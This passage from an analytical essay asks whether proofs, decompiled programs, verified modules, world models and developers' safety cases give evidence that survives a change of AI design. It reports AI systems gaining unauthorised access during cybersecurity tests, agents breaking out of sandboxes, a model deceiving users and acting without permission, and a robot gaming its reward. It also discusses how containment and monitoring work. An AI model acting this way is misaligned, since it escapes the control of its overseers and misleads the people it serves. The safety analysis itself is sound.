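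The method is hard to scale because the proof has to allow for small errors building up. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of several weight tables with an approximation, every individual error was small. But they didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee worthless. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up in practice. Arguing about typical errors instead of worst cases might avoid the problem, but it would give up the certainty of a proof.

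Later work has used the method mainly to test explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn any causal explanation into a proof and judge the explanation by how tight and how short the proof is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. It also outlines how, in principle, to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in several layers using one shared set of features.

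Depth is a problem because language models have dozens of layers, and the bound on the error can grow with each one. The error after each layer is at most the previous error times the most that the layer can magnify a difference, plus any new error. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.001, the bound is about 1 after ten layers and about 1,000 after twenty.

### A decompiled program as evidence about the network

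If someone proves that a decompiled program never does anything harmful, the network can do harm only on inputs where the two differ, so its rate of harm is at most the mismatch rate. Huang and colleagues counted a transformer as decompiled at 90% match accuracy, which allows a mismatch on one input in ten.

The Breakout programs did much better, with no mismatch in 49,189 game states. If the true mismatch rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that still fits the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

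| Independent samples without a mismatch | Highest mismatch rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 49,189 | 0.006% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A mismatch rate of 0.006%, the upper limit, would still mean about 61 mismatches in a million decisions. The limit also assumes independent samples, but each game state is nearly the same as the one before it. If the states had come from 100 games and each game counted as one sample, the limit would be 3%.

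The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this matters. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later searched a much wider collection of about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

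If each incident counts as one transcript, the rate is about one in 47,000 in the narrow collection and one in 120 million in the wide one. A random sample of 49,189 transcripts would have about a 65% chance of including an incident if drawn from the narrow collection, but only 0.04% if drawn from the wide one. A hidden trigger is even harder to find by sampling, because ordinary inputs may never contain it.

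The program may also add little to ordinary testing. If a tester can recognise harm, running the network on the same 49,189 inputs and finding no harm gives the same 0.006% limit without a program. The program is more useful when it helps testers choose new inputs, or when the weights support an argument about untested inputs, as they do for Astra's Breakout network.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof instead of sampling for part of this problem. Its algorithms find a circuit inside a network and prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs, for example every image that differs from a given photo by less than a set amount per pixel. The experiments covered vision models. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but a trigger could still lie outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply.

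Findings about a network's internals need evidence beyond agreement on outputs to carry over to the decompiled program. For example, a finding that the network uses a certain variable carries over only if the program has a matching variable. The intervention tests described earlier can provide evidence of a match, but passing them isn't conclusive.

### A compiled module inside a trained model

When an engineer compiles a calculator into a language model, any proof of correctness covers only the calculator. The rest of the model still determines when to use it, what numbers to give it and what to do with the answer. For example, Granite sometimes added a decimal part after Sah's circuit had written a correct number. The Qwen model with a compiled story writer correctly called or skipped it for 56 of 60 messages, so even if the story writer were proven to work perfectly, the whole system would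 still be wrong about 7% of the time.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) proposes research on building systems from smaller verified components, with chains of verification that start from the hardware. Each component must guarantee what the next one assumes. A proof that a calculator gives the right answer assumes that it receives the right numbers, so a full chain would also need a proof that the language model converts "fifteen hundred" to 1,500. Nobody has such proofs for ordinary language.

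A module can protect the whole system if every action has to pass through it. If a verified module blocks any payment above 100 euros and the model has no other way to pay, no larger payment can leave the system, whatever the model does. This guarantee still holds if the model is replaced. The model could still send two payments of 60 euros, because the rule limits each payment, not the total. The proof shows only that the module follows its rule, and someone still has to choose the right rule.

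### A symbolic successor with learned rules

Some researchers expect that systems combining networks with explicit rules will be safer. In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, claims that such systems will be reliable, efficient, explainable and safe. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2026) includes "assurances" among its four principles for the field. In an earlier article, he suggests that checks built into the architecture could even offer an alternative to regulation, but adds that there is a long way to go.

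The 2025 essay *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning and the road to AGI* describes how developers could extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about the rules formally, build the checked knowledge back into the network, and train it further. In one example, a system learns to compare the heights of towers of blocks. Developers might extract the rule that if tower A is taller than tower B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Unlike a network's learned comparisons, this rule is correct for towers of any height.

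The guarantee covers the rule, but the essay concedes that extracted rules describe a network only "up to fidelity error". So if the network still makes the decisions, the decompiling case applies again. If the system applies the rule itself, its reasoning is sound, but a network still has to look at the images and judge which tower is taller. If it misjudges 2% of pairs independently, a chain of ten comparisons has about an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake. d'Avila Garcez argues that explicit rules stop errors from building up, which is true of the reasoning steps, but the rules can't correct the network's misjudgments of the images.

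Further learning can also revise a rule that the data contradict, so a proof about the old rules may not hold for the new ones. The essay calls extracting knowledge from a large language model daunting, "if not impossible", and recommends extracting it from small parts of a network during training.

Decompiling a trained network into a symbolic program may not remove a bad goal. Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the camera. A faithful decompiler would turn this behaviour into a rule such as "if there is dirt in view, cover the camera". Worries about learned goals still apply to the symbolic program, because its behaviour comes from training with the faulty reward.

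A short explicit rule is easy to spot and delete, but many learned programs are harder to read. Lee and colleagues couldn't work out in general how a learned program of 2,145 lines ranks tokens. In such a program, the same goal could be spread over hundreds of small adjustments. Having code instead of weights then helps only to the extent that someone can understand or verify the code.

If a language model writes the rules, the safety concern shifts to that model. A complete specification and a proof that the program meets it would make the model's goals irrelevant to that program. Without both, evidence about how the model behaves is also evidence about the program, and a developer who changes the model loses that evidence.

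*The Singapore Consensus* describes reducing the problem by extracting only some of what a network has learned and turning it into formally verified code. A physicist could write a program that steers a rocket, but couldn't write down the image processing by which they recognise their mother. The rocket program would contain nothing else the physicist knows, so it would have little knowledge with which to pursue an unwanted goal. This is a good reason to expect some symbolic successors to be safer, but it doesn't help with tasks such as recognising faces, which still need a network.

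### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

A proof that a system follows its rules doesn't show what happens outside the computer when it follows them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with quantitative guarantees that rely on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states the property the system must satisfy, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies it in the world model.

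For example, a specification could require that a warehouse robot never moves while it is within one metre of a person. In the world model, people move at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot takes one second to stop and travels at most 1 metre in that time. If the robot starts braking whenever someone is 4 metres away, it stops at least 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 metre from them.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether a neural network or a program controls the robot. Developers could therefore keep the specification and world model when they change the controller, and would only have to verify that the new controller always brakes at 4 metres.

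But the guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. Someone cycling towards the robot at 5 metres per second would reach it before it stopped. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore asks that a world model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. The model can leave out other effects, but someone has to judge which ones.

Developers may also use a world model that a network has learned, in which case they again need evidence about a trained network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that such a model is safe. A model could predict warehouse traffic well on average and still miss a cyclist. Errors in its observations, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model updates.

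### What developers' safety cases rest on

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By this definition, a new system or setting needs a new case, though the new case can reuse parts of an old one.

AI companies had begun to write documents of this kind by 2026, but with weaker evidence than a proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they can't easily be made as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups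 the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring and notes that they don't cover deployment.

Anthropic's August report argues that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout its models' behaviour. It bases this on experience with earlier models, models deliberately trained in adversarial ways, the specific training of the models it covers, and an alignment assessment. It adds that monitoring is likely to limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also used earlier models, training incentives and an alignment assessment.

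These arguments depend on different properties, so a change of design would affect them differently:

| Part of the argument | What it depends on | After a switch to a very different design |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models (Anthropic) | Similar models and training | Mostly lost until experience builds up |
| The training is unlikely to produce bad goals (Anthropic) | The training process | Needs a new argument if the training changes |
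| Alignment assessment (Anthropic) | Outputs, and realistic tests | Anthropic can rerun the tests |
| Monitoring of a model's reasoning (OpenAI) | Reasoning that the system writes out | Lost if it doesn't write any |
| Containment (OpenAI) | The barriers, and what the system can do | Holds unless the system is better at escaping |

OpenAI relies heavily on the last row. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains models without live internet access, in sandboxes on isolated machines. OpenAI tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. But it also says that sandboxing alone isn't enough, as shown in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Containment evidence for a weak system may not hold for a stronger one of the same design.

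Companies also carry evidence from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, still assesses catastrophic harm from misalignment as unlikely and refers to the August report for the reasons. This is reasonable if the new model resembles the earlier ones, but the August report warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

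Outside review of these arguments is still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent evaluator. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say it made no redactions and that they didn't change their conclusions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

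### Whether a new design voids most of the evidence

A change of design would arguably invalidate most of this evidence. Developers mostly test one kind of network, trained in similar ways, and what they learn may not hold even for the next model in a series. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model deceived users more often than its predecessor and acted without asking permission. If evidence can fail to carry over between two such similar models, it seems unlikely to carry over from a transformer to a symbolic system.

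Some safety tools would also stop working on a rule-based system. OpenAI monitors its models with classifiers that read a network's internal activity at every token (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026), so it would need a different monitor for a rule-based system.

One reply is that developers would lose the old results but could rerun many of the tests, as they already do for each new model. They could rerun a test of whether a system deceives users, for example, because it needs only the system's outputs. GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reply as well as the objection, because OpenAI discovered the problem by testing the new model instead of trusting the old results.

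A developer who retrains a transformer may lose more safety evidence than one who compiles a program into weights. An exact compiler replaces a readable program with a network that gives the same outputs. Further training can change any output, even though it keeps the design. This is also a problem for the objection, which depends on the assumption that a bigger change of form destroys more evidence.

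Safety standards meant for every design can still rely on a measure that only some systems have. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards in December to cover different technical approaches. The proposal would set capability limits using a model's perplexity on text, together with other evaluations. A system that gives a single answer without probabilities has no perplexity score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor a model. Developers could assess this for any design, though by different methods.

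Developers can't rerun their experience with earlier models, but they could build up new experience with small systems of the new design before training large ones. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Evidence from small systems helps only if large ones behave similarly, and developers would have little reason to assume this about a design they had never scaled up.
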